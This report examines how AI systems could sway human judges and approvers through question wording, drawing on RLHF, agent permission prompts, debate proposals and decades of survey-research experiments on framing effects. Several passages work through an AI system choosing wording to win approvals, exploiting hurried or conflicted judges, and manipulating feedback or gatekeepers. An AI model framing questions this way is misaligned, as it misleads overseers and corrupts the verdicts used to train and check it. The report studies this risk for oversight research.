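# Question framing as a way for AI systems to manipulate human judges

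## Where an AI system chooses the words a human judge answers

Question framing is the choice of words, order and answer options for a question whose subject matter stays the same. For example, a pollster can ask residents either "Should the city keep the night bus?" or "Should the city scrap the night bus?" Survey researchers have long known that people may express different opinions depending on the wording.

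Question framing matters for AI because companies train and check AI systems partly through people's answers. In this report, a judge is a person whose answer trains, scores or authorises an AI system, and a verdict is that answer, whether a yes or no, a choice between options, or a rating. The company usually writes the question, but sometimes the AI system does. If the system's training also rewards one verdict over another, that training can optimise the wording of the question to get the rewarded verdict.

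### How a verdict reaches an AI system

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some behaviour more than the rest, so each piece of behaviour needs a score. A video game already provides one. Nobody has a formula for the quality of an essay or a medical summary, so people have to score those, and they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual solution. Developers show a person two outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict such choices. The reward model then supplies the rewards, so people need to answer far fewer questions.

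*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the full procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train the reward model on the results. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started. Companies usually repeat this process, gathering more comparisons and updating the reward model as the system changes.

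In the most common version, the reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)])

The formula gives a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first response when both have the same score, about 73% when the first scores 1 higher, and about 88% when it scores 2 higher. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as the statistical problem of inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and vary between people. The formula includes the prompt and each response, but not the words of the question that the judge answered. If those words swayed a verdict, the model can only treat their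 influence as noise or credit it to one of the responses.

One variant, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) covers this method. Developers can also have another AI model do the comparing, which is cheap but may pass on that model's own biases. People are still involved, though. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material it used in the later stages of training Gemini.

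### Who writes the question

The allowed set is the set of wordings that a protocol lets an AI system use for a given question. In an ordinary RLHF comparison, the AI system writes the two outputs but the developer writes the question, so the system has no choice of wording. It has more choice in four other arrangements: clarifying questions and requests for approval, which are in everyday use in 2026, and split-up questions and debate, which are research proposals.

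Clarifying questions give the system the most room to choose the words a person answers. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, works as an agent on a programming task and the instructions leave several ways open, it can stop and ask the user a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input* explains that Claude generates both the questions and the options, while the developer displays them and returns the user's selections. Developers cannot add their own questions to this flow. The guide's sample question is "How should I format the output?", with the options "Summary" and "Detailed", each with a short description. According to Anthropic, one call to the question tool can carry up to four questions with two to four options each, and a developer may add an "Other" box for free text. Within that format, Claude chooses the wording, the order and the options.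 There is a good reason for this, since an agent that cannot ask has to guess. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* recounts that the company built the tool to make Claude better at asking questions.

The developer and the model each write part of a request for approval. In the guide's sample code, a program prints the command that Claude proposes to run, Claude's own description of it if there is one, and then the developer's question, "Allow this action? (y/n)". ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agent also requests permission before "actions of consequence".

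Usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) give a rough ceiling on how much wording could raise approval rates. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex. Even a perfectly persuasive description could add only three percentage points to that rate. Wording could raise approval of plans much more, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and a plan is a longer piece of the model's own prose. These figures are averages, but the few commands that users refuse may be the ones where a refusal matters most.

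Permission prompts are also getting rarer. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default sent each action to an automated check instead of to the user. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way, but it may also ask the user directly for approval. So a larger share of the decisions left to users will concern actions that the check has already blocked.

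Some proposals address questions that are too hard for any judge to answer directly. One of them, iterated amplification, splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) describes a version in which people break the questions down and models learn to match the way they do it. A model that has learned this can split questions itself, and it would then word the smaller questions too. A judge who sees only one small question, such as whether a given sentence agrees with a given table, has little context to help them notice an odd choice of words.

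The other proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems receive a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

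The debaters word everything except the opening question, and how much their wording matters depends on where the argument ends. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. One system states a total and the totals for each half of the range, and the other points to the half where the count is wrong. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. The debaters' phrasing doesn't affect that check. Another of their sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", and a debate about it will most likely end with an English sentence about Eve that one of the debaters wrote.

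*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) noted that researchers had tried amplification and debate only in toy settings. Work has continued since, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still treats the human side of debate as an open problem and lists a newer variant, prover-estimator debate, as untested.

### Irving and Askell's premise

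The worry about wording in AI training goes back at least to Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI. They considered teaching AI systems human values by asking people a very large number of questions about what they want and training on the answers. People don't answer all such questions reliably, so doubts about the plan aren't limited to the machine learning. They expected "different ways of asking questions to interact with human biases in different ways", with some ways producing better answers than others.

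Their main example compares "Do you prefer A or B?" with the same question asked in light of a particular argument. They thought people might answer the bare question less accurately, since they would rely mostly on quick intuition. They also suggested that developers who know which kinds of question people answer badly could switch to more reliable ones. For example, stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "10 people in 100" instead of "10%", may reduce some well-known errors.

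This was a premise, and the paper reports no controlled test of it. Irving and Askell wrote it to recruit social scientists who could run such tests. They do describe an informal debate between two experts in which the judge, a layperson, picked the expert who was lying because the judge had misunderstood the question, which was whether two classes of computing problem are probably the same. The honest expert never found out about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. A single case proves little, but here the verdict depended on how the judge read the question, while both debaters were arguing about the answer. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

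There was little direct evidence from AI oversight for years afterwards. In its agenda, UK AISI lists how small changes to the inputs affect oversight schemes with real people in them as a question on which it knew of no earlier work. Survey researchers have tested the premise much more thoroughly than AI researchers have.

Irving and Askell were thinking of a well-meaning designer who looks for the wording that brings out people's best judgement. Their premise also applies to a system that gains from a particular answer. Strategic framing is framing selected for its effect on the verdict. The system may plan this selection, or it may result from training alone. If a system tries many phrasings and is rewarded whenever the judge approves, it will drift towards the phrasings that produce more approvals.

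Kenton and colleagues define manipulation similarly. They call a system's message manipulative if the person's response serves the system's training objective and came about because the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind or placed them under pressure. The definition does not require intent. They admit that it is broad enough to cover frightening pictures about the dangers of smoking. They were particularly worried that a system might manipulate a person into giving it better feedback, or talk a human gatekeeper into allowing it more freedom. The first is a risk wherever human verdicts train a system, and the second wherever a person approves an agent's actions.

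### One summary, two questions

Suppose an AI system has written a one-page summary of a medical trial, and a reviewer has to pass or reject it. The summary states the main result correctly but omits that a fifth of the patients dropped out. The system can ask the reviewer either "Is this summary acceptable?" or "Does this summary have serious faults?"

The reviewer's instructions define an acceptable summary as one without serious faults, so saying "yes" when asked if a summary is acceptable means the same as saying "no" when asked if it has serious faults. The two questions are equivalent wordings, meaning that a consistent person with fixed views would give matching answers to them. Suppose that 70 of 100 reviewers say a summary is acceptable, while 45 of another 100, chosen in the same way, say it has serious faults, so 55 pass it. The wording shift, the change in verdicts caused by replacing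 one equivalent wording with another, is 15 percentage points. Since the summary and the standard were the same, the two pass rates can't both accurately measure what reviewers think of it. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any gap too large to be chance. A system that earns a reward for each pass would collect 15 more per 100 reviewers by always asking about acceptability, without improving the summary.

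Without that instruction, a reviewer could, without contradiction, find no serious faults in the summary and still reject it as too clumsy to use. Questions that sound alike often differ in meaning. Irving and Askell mention an experimental game in which one player, the trustee, decides how much of another player's money to return. How much the trustee *should* return is a question about fairness, while how much most trustees *do* return is a question about habit, so different answers to the two do not show a framing effect.

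A question can also stress one true fact over another. "Is this summary, which reports the main result correctly, acceptable?" and "Is this summary, which omits the drop-outs, acceptable?" can both accurately describe the same summary. A reviewer who had missed the omission learns about it from the second question and may be right to change the verdict. Any difference between the answers then reflects both new information and framing, so it is harder to show that anyone made a mistake. For a reviewer who already had both facts in mind, the difference is close to a pure effect of wording. Experiments with selective emphasis therefore need a separate label, because they do not measure the same thing as experiments with equivalent wordings.

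Framing a question also differs from adding new arguments or falsehoods, which belong to the study of persuasion and deception. The system might argue that the result still stands because equal numbers dropped out of both groups, or falsely claim that two statisticians have already approved the summary. A reviewer can weigh the argument and look up the drop-out figures, and can check the false claim by asking for the statisticians' names. But the questions "Is this summary acceptable?" and "Does this summary have serious faults?" contain no claim that a fact-checker could mark as false.

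## How a person turns a question into a verdict

Under the model in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), a reviewer answers a question like "Is this summary acceptable?" in four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and selecting a response. Tourangeau and Rasinski later expanded the model in a book with Lance Rips, and Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011) lists the smaller tasks within each step. The wording of the question can affect every step.

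To understand the question, the reviewer has to interpret its key words. "Serious faults" might mean only false statements, or it might include omissions. A reviewer who takes it to mean only false statements will pass the summary of the medical trial, because everything in it is true. The instructions may define the term, but not every reviewer will remember the definition.

People recall different things depending on what the question prompts them to look for. A reviewer asked about "faults" is prompted to search for them, and may then wonder how many patients finished the trial. If asked whether the work is "acceptable", the reviewer may think first of the correct main result and stop searching.

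The reviewer then has to weigh the correct result against the missing drop-outs. People also draw conclusions from how easily things come to mind, so a reviewer who struggles to think of faults may decide there aren't any.

Finally, the reviewer has to turn the judgement into a yes or a no. "Decent, but a bit thin" is neither, so the reviewer needs a cut-off. That cut-off may differ depending on whether the question asks if the work is "acceptable" or if it has "serious faults".

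People don't always take these steps in order, and some answer before they reach the end of the question. Separating the steps is still useful, because the same 15-point gap between two wordings could arise at any of them, and the remedy depends on which. For example, a clear definition of "serious" helps reviewers interpret the question and decide where the cut-off is, but it doesn't help a reviewer who never thought about drop-outs.

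### Opinions that people don't have ready

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no finished opinion to report when they are asked a question. If so, wording may affect the opinion they form, as well as how they understand the question and report their answer. Converse found that people's answers to the same question changed from one interview to the next, and concluded that many had been choosing almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Such answers are known as non-attitudes, and some of the comparisons used to train reward models may be non-attitudes too.

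*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that Converse mistook mixed opinions for a lack of opinions. It describes a teacher who told an interviewer that the country faced an educational crisis and that the government had to spend more. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had opinions in both interviews, but different ones came to mind.

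Their theory has three axioms. First, most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which the theory calls considerations. Second, they answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Third, chance partly determines which considerations are salient, but whatever a person has thought about recently is more likely to come to mind, including anything the question has just mentioned.

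Zaller and Feldman tested this by asking people to say what came to mind on questions such as whether the government should guarantee jobs. When people had to stop and think before answering, about three quarters showed some sign of conflict. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether someone would change their answer a month later, but conflict across the two interviews did predict it. People often didn't notice that they were torn. A reviewer who feels sure of a verdict might therefore have given the opposite one if the question had brought different thoughts to mind.

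The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, so the way a question is asked helps shape the preference. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over a bet with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. Similarly, a reviewer might prefer one summary in a direct comparison but give the other a higher mark out of ten.

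Researchers still disagree about why people give unstable answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found across 53 surveys that an average of 23% of people gave different answers to the same two-option question within one survey. They reject the explanation that people lack real opinions ("non-attitudes") and argue that people have real preferences but choose with some inherent randomness. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four separate contests. Candidate A was the better bet each time, but about 45% of people did not choose A every time.

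Jenke and King also asked the same lead-in question before the repeated question both times, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds. Answers became hardly any more stable, which is evidence against Zaller and Feldman's explanation of random changes, at least for the questions Jenke and King used. The result doesn't show that wording is harmless, and they accept that such prompts can push answers in one direction.

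### Which judges move most

Random answers alone don't produce a wording shift. If 100 reviewers toss a coin to decide whether the summary is acceptable, about 50 will say yes. If another 100 toss a coin to decide whether it has serious faults, about 50 will say no, so the pass rate is the same. But if all the reviewers say "yes" to whatever they read, they will all pass the summary under the first wording and fail it under the second. A system can therefore use wording to exploit careless judges only if their answers lean in a predictable direction.

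The survey researcher Jon Krosnick uses the term "satisficing" for settling for an answer that is good enough. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps with less care. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgement and pick an answer that looks reasonable, for example by agreeing with whatever the statement says, which is called acquiescence. Satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder and as the person's ability or motivation falls. Anthropic suspects that many Claude Code users approve permission prompts by reflex, which would be strong satisficing.

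Judges who do think about the question can still be moved, and a toy version of Zaller and Feldman's theory shows which ones. Suppose that one wording always brings to mind a point in favour of passing the summary, and the other always brings to mind a point against. The reviewer also recalls *n* other points, where *n* is even. Each of these favours passing with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and the reviewer goes with the majority. The wording then decides the verdict only when the other points are tied, so the wording shift is the chance of a tie:

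shift = C(*n*, *n*/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2)

C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the *n* points. The table gives the shift in percentage points.

| Other points recalled | Evenly divided reviewer (*p* = 0.5) | Reviewer strongly in favour (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 18 |
| 4 | 38 | 5 |

If a reviewer recalls nothing else, the wording alone determines their verdict, whatever they would have thought on reflection. More thought reduces the effect of the wording for both reviewers, but much less for the divided one. The real effects are surely smaller than the model's, since no wording works on everyone. The model predicts only the pattern, in which wording sways hurried people and divided people most.

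The evidence fits this account reasonably well for people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted answers by 19 percentage points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Other people's answers didn't shift. So earlier questions can influence people with mixed feelings about an issue even when they care about it.

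It is less clear whether people with weak views are more easily swayed by wording. Many researchers assumed that intense, important or confident opinions would resist changes of wording. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) tested this assumption in 27 experiments within national surveys. Zaller and Feldman cite it for the conclusion that such effects "ensnare all types of respondents". Choosing judges with firm opinions may therefore protect against framing less than one would hope.

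Jenke and King provide the best recent figures on time and difficulty, although they measured how often people contradict themselves when the wording stays the same. People with two seconds to answer contradicted themselves about half the time, no better than chance, and people with six seconds did so 26% of the time. Questions that took longer to read and understand also got less stable answers. These figures show that hurried judges have little opinion of their own to weigh against what the wording suggests, but they don't prove that hurried judges are easier to steer, because random answers wouldn't shift with the wording.

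### A different judgement or a different "yes"

Survey researchers have studied the word pair "forbid" and "allow" more closely than most. People are generally more willing to say that the government should not forbid something than that it should allow it. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the two verbs change what people think or only how they report it. In two experiments, one about the environment and one about ethnic groups, she compared how answers to the two kinds of question correlated and found that both measured the same attitude. This suggests that the wording affects the last step, when a person turns an opinion into a yes or a no.

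Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled that last step. They fitted their model to the answers and response times for "allow" questions, then used it to predict those for "forbid" questions. The predictions worked when "forbid" had a higher threshold, as though people needed more of a push before answering. One likely reason is that "yes, forbid it" sounds extreme to someone with moderate views. But in ten further experiments, reported in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman found that this explains only part of the difference. People also had a less definite idea of what a yes or no to "allow" meant, so the same answer could stand for a wider range of opinions.

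Suppose each reviewer privately scores the summary from 0 to 10, calls it acceptable at 6 or above, and says it has serious faults only below 4. A reviewer whose score is 5 fails it when asked whether it is acceptable and passes it when asked whether it has serious faults, with no change of opinion. Here the question about faults earns more passes, whereas in the earlier invented figures the question about acceptability did. Real experiments have gone both ways. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports twelve experiments in which people judged the quality of texts. For five of thirteen pairs of adjectives, people were readier to reject the negative word than to endorse the positive one. The article notes that earlier studies of other word pairs mostly found acquiescence, a tendency to say yes, which has the opposite effect. A system therefore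 couldn't safely work out from first principles which wording would earn more passes, and would have to find out by trial and error.

Zaller and Feldman's theory places the change earlier, in what people retrieve and therefore in the judgement itself. Tourangeau and Rasinski allow for changes at any of the four steps. These positions are compatible if different wordings work in different ways. Holleman's case is strong for "forbid" and "allow", which both direct attention to the same policy, but weaker for a word like "faults", which also affects what the reviewer looks for.

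Someone who has to act on the verdict needs to know which has happened. If the wording only moved the cut-off, the reviewers' opinions haven't changed, and a developer can still rank a hundred summaries by their pass rates, provided that reviewers answered the same question about each. The pass rate itself means little until the developer knows where the cut-off lies, especially for borderline summaries. The ranking becomes unreliable if the system can pick a different question for each summary, because a weak summary with a favourable question may then rank above a better one.

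If the wording changed the judgement, reviewers have no opinion independent of the wording for the developer to recover. Averaging the two pass rates gives a number that depends on which two wordings the developer chose. The developer has to decide what a reviewer ought to consider, such as the drop-outs, and make sure every reviewer considers it.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that it can be sensible for a judge's answer to shift with the wording. People don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice between two descriptions (called frames in this literature) that neither description states. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone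 has been drinking from it.

Wording can reveal approval in the same way. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie also asked people to describe a team's record to a manager, and those people were more likely to mention the successes when the team was strong. The choice of words therefore worked as an implicit recommendation, which the people allocating the money had reason to take into account.

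Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent when the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. This is a stricter test than logical equivalence. The two questions about the medical summary may fail it. If a colleague asks "Does this summary have serious faults?", the reviewer may reasonably suspect that the colleague has spotted one.

A simpler rival explanation is that people prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat" just because "lean" has more pleasant associations (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) reports an experiment that separates the effect of these associations from the effect of what people infer from the frame. One group read a description in one of two frames and wrote down what they inferred about the usual standard. A second group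 saw those inferences with a full description that favoured neither frame. The second group's ratings still differed in the usual way, so the inferences alone can produce the effect, though the associations may also contribute.

McKenzie and colleagues add that some choices have no single right answer. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. Likewise, a reviewer may have no settled view of how much completeness to give up for brevity. If such a reviewer passes the summary under one wording and fails it under the other, neither verdict is necessarily a mistake. This is still a problem for the person relying on the verdict, because the system can then determine the outcome by choosing the wording.

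### When the speaker wants a "yes"

The inference from a speaker's wording works only if the wording depends on the facts. Suppose that half of all summaries are good, and that an honest colleague asks "Is this acceptable?" about 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. On hearing that question, the reviewer can work out the chance that the summary is good:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

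The question could instead come from a system that earns a reward for every pass and has learned to always ask whether a summary is acceptable. The question is then equally likely for good and bad summaries, so it carries no information, and the chance that the summary is good stays at one half. A reviewer who reads it as they would read a colleague's question will still put the chance at two thirds. Reading the question this way works well with honest speakers, but here it makes the reviewer too generous to every bad summary.

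People can stop drawing conclusions from a speaker's choice of frame, at least in a simple game. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, paired 146 students as messengers and guessers. The messenger chose between two frames, and the guesser used the choice to infer whether the reference point was high or low. For sixteen rounds both players scored when the guess was right, and the messengers' choices were informative. For the next sixteen the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. Messengers stopped choosing frames according to the reference point, and guessers stopped drawing systematically different conclusions from them. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that the framing effect was consistently smaller when speaker and listener competed instead of collaborating. Limiting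 the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced the effect only occasionally.

Telling people that the wording means nothing seems to help less. In another of Leong's experiments, people learned that a computer had picked the frame at random, and the framing effect was as large as before. This fits the idea that the effect comes partly from pleasant and unpleasant associations, although people may also have ignored a detail in a made-up story.

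A reviewer of AI output is in a weaker position than Leong and McKenzie's guessers, who knew the scoring rules and saw the result of each round. The reviewer may not know what the system gains from a pass or whether the last verdict was right. The conflict of interest is also harder to see, because the messengers in the competitive rounds always wanted a wrong answer, but a system that gains from a pass benefits from the right answer whenever the summary is good. A reviewer could work with it through a long run of good summaries and have good reason to trust its questions when a bad summary arrives.

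## Word choice: equivalent questions that get different answers

In 1941, Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment with equivalent wordings. It was a split-ballot experiment, a survey in which random halves of the sample get different versions of one question. One half heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Anyone who wouldn't allow the speeches ought to forbid them, so the two halves should have opposed the speeches about equally often. Kathy Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

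That is a wording shift of 21 percentage points. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, a shift of 16 points, probably because it also counts people with no opinion. Each person answered only one version, so nobody can tell who would have switched. But if the two halves were alike, at least 21 in every 100 people with an opinion held one that depended on the verb. The true share is higher if the wording pushed some people the other way, since opposite moves cancel out.

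### "Forbid" and "allow" after Rugg

Researchers have since repeated the test in several countries, on subjects from X-rated films to salt on icy roads. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a series of these experiments in the United States in the 1970s. Runestone Academy's textbook exercise *Example 3.1* gives the counts from a 1976 test that was probably one of theirs. In one group, 189 of 432 people would allow speeches in favour of communism, so 56% would not. In the other group, 161 of 409 people, or 39%, would forbid them. A pollster could therefore have reported either that most Americans would not allow such speeches or that most would not forbid them. In Rugg's experiment, the majority was on the same side with both wordings.

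Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, collects some later results. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In the US General Social Survey of the same year, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. But when the same survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", the two verbs gave 34% and 35%. Frankovic considers double-digit gaps the exception.

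*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) pooled the results of all forbid/allow research since 1940. On average, the gap was quite large and in the same direction as Rugg's, but its size varied enormously between experiments. Kamoen and colleagues interpret the meta-analysis to mean that most new experiments with these verbs would show a gap in the usual direction and a few would show the reverse, but its size would be unpredictable.

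With other pairs of words, acquiescence is more common. In a 1967 study that Kamoen and colleagues cite, it appeared for most pairs of statements, such as "Advertising results in better products for the public" and the same statement with "poorer". But in their own experiments on the quality of texts, readers rated a text as more personal when the question asked how impersonal it was, by an average of 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. Their task was much like rating AI-written summaries.

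The largest replication of Rugg's test is also the hardest to interpret. Klein and colleagues put his question to 36 groups in the United States and elsewhere, replacing "the United States" with each group's own country. They found the effect in nearly every group, with an overall size of 1.96 on a standardised scale, which divides the gap between the two wordings by the usual spread of answers. For yes-or-no answers, that would mean a gap of about 70 points, more than three times Rugg's. A gap that big would be easy to explain if the analysis had compared how often people said "yes" to each question. A consistent person who favours free speech says "yes" to "allow" and "no" to "forbid", so those shares should differ widely even if wording has no effect. Whether or not the analysis made this comparison, the 1.96 isn't a safe measure of how much wording changes people's answers.

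### Voters who wanted a useful answer

In *Positive vs. Negative* (2016), Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues tested users of a voting advice application, a website that asks people about policies and then shows them which parties agree with them. Unlike people answering a pollster, these users had something to gain from answering carefully. Before the 2014 municipal elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht, the researchers varied the polarity of 16 of the site's 30 statements, so that some visitors read a positive version and others a negative one. For example, visitors read either that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in the city centre" or "banned from" it. The political parties approved the extra versions, so people with opposing interests had accepted the rewritten statements as fair.

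The results cover 31,112 users, who answered on a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". In six statements, the negative version used an opposite, such as "ban" for "allow". These negative versions made users seem slightly more favourable to the thing in question, raising the average from 3.03 to 3.08, the equivalent of one user in twenty moving by one step. In the other ten statements, the negative version used a word like "not", as in "The municipality cannot cut down on social work", and the average rose by only 0.02.

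Holleman and colleagues report small standardised effects of 0.13 and 0.05, which they calculated by dividing the shift in answers by the spread between the average answers to different questions. Most researchers divide by the spread between people's answers to the same question, which is about three times as large here. The figures comparable with other experiments are therefore roughly 0.04 and 0.02.

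The effect of wording surely varies from statement to statement, and a small average could hide large shifts in opposite directions. If it does, a system free to choose which questions to reword could shift answers much more than the average suggests. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of statements like the first six, the effect would lie between −0.59 and +0.69 scale points. However, this range seems to come from how much the statements differ in popularity, and a statement can be very popular under both wordings, so the range doesn't show how much the effect varies.

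There are other reasons to be careful with the result. The five-point scale may have softened the effect, since earlier forbid/allow experiments found smaller gaps on finer scales than with a yes-or-no question. The researchers also left out anyone who finished within two minutes or gave the same answer to every statement. Excluding them makes sense in a study of voters, but some of the people who check AI systems are just as hurried, and an overseer can't always remove them.

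The third reason is that the experiment can't separate the effect of negative words from the effect of proposing a change. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, point out that statements with words like "ban" always proposed a change, because the thing was currently allowed, while negative statements with "not" always described how things already stood. In their own analysis of the same users, wording made no overall difference to how often people answered "no opinion", but users gave about one-seventh fewer of these answers when a statement said, for example, that a tax should be "abolished" rather than that it should continue. Wording can therefore affect whether people give a verdict, as well as which verdict they give.

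### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing "allow" to "forbid" reverses the question, but in 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman kept the question the same and changed how they described the options. Their participants imagined an outbreak of disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

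Both versions describe the same programmes. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72% of the first group chose the certain option, but only 22% of the second group did, with the other 78% choosing the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people avoiding risks when an outcome looks like a gain and taking them when it looks like a loss.

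Later experiments have confirmed the effect but found it to be roughly half as large. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, summarises the meta-analyses, several of them his own. The first, from 1998, covered about 30,000 participants in over 100 studies and found a standardised effect of 0.31. Another, limited to problems modelled on the disease problem, found that 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 percentage points.

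In 2018 Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and of researchers to shelve dull ones. Such corrections usually shrink the estimated effect, but this one gave 0.52, larger than the uncorrected estimate from twenty years before. Kühberger takes this to mean that publication bias isn't a problem here. An upward correction is odd, so it would be rash to rely on it alone. Klein and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they fixed their analysis in advance and reported every sample. They found an effect of 0.60.

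The effect also persists when the story changes. DeKay and colleagues, whose work Kühberger reviews, replaced human lives with animals, crops or money, varied the size of the stakes, used thirteen different probabilities and reversed the order of the options. The average shift was about 26 points, and few of the changes affected it much.

People who do small online tasks for pay may be the most relevant participants for AI oversight, because they also compare the outputs of AI systems. *Online panels in social science research* reports that on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks, 73.7% of workers chose the certain option under the gain wording and 41.0% under the loss wording. About a quarter of these workers had seen the problem before, and the wording influenced them as much as it influenced the newcomers. On a second panel, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%. The wording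 shifted the answers of people who failed that panel's screening test no more than it shifted anyone else's.

Some people dispute that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live. When the political scientist James Druckman described the certain option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 dead, the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that this could be because people saw both the positive and the negative word, or both numbers. In either case, the shift depends on leaving out half of the outcome.

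The disease problem involves a moral choice, and some philosophers have argued that framing effects make moral intuitions untrustworthy. Joanna Demaree-Cotton examined the experiments behind this argument in 2016 and estimated that about four in five moral verdicts would stay the same under a different wording, which fits well with the 22-point shift in Kühberger's pooled studies. People can tolerate this much instability in their moral intuitions, but an AI system that can choose the wording can win many of the closer decisions if the verdicts that change mostly move in one direction.

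### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

One of the largest wording effects in survey research comes from two phrases that may not mean the same thing. Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey has asked some Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, about a quarter of the first group said the country spent too little, compared with nearly two thirds of the second.

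Some of this difference may arise because the two phrases refer to different spending. "Welfare" suggests particular government programmes, above all cash benefits, which many Americans thought were wasteful or supported people who could work. "Assistance to the poor" can also include job training, free school meals or help for disabled people. Someone who wants more money for school meals and less for cash benefits can consistently say that the country spends "too little" on assistance to the poor and "too much" on welfare. Other people may have wanted the same programmes in both cases but disliked the word "welfare". The percentages alone can't show how many people were in each group. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same list of programmes and vary only the name.

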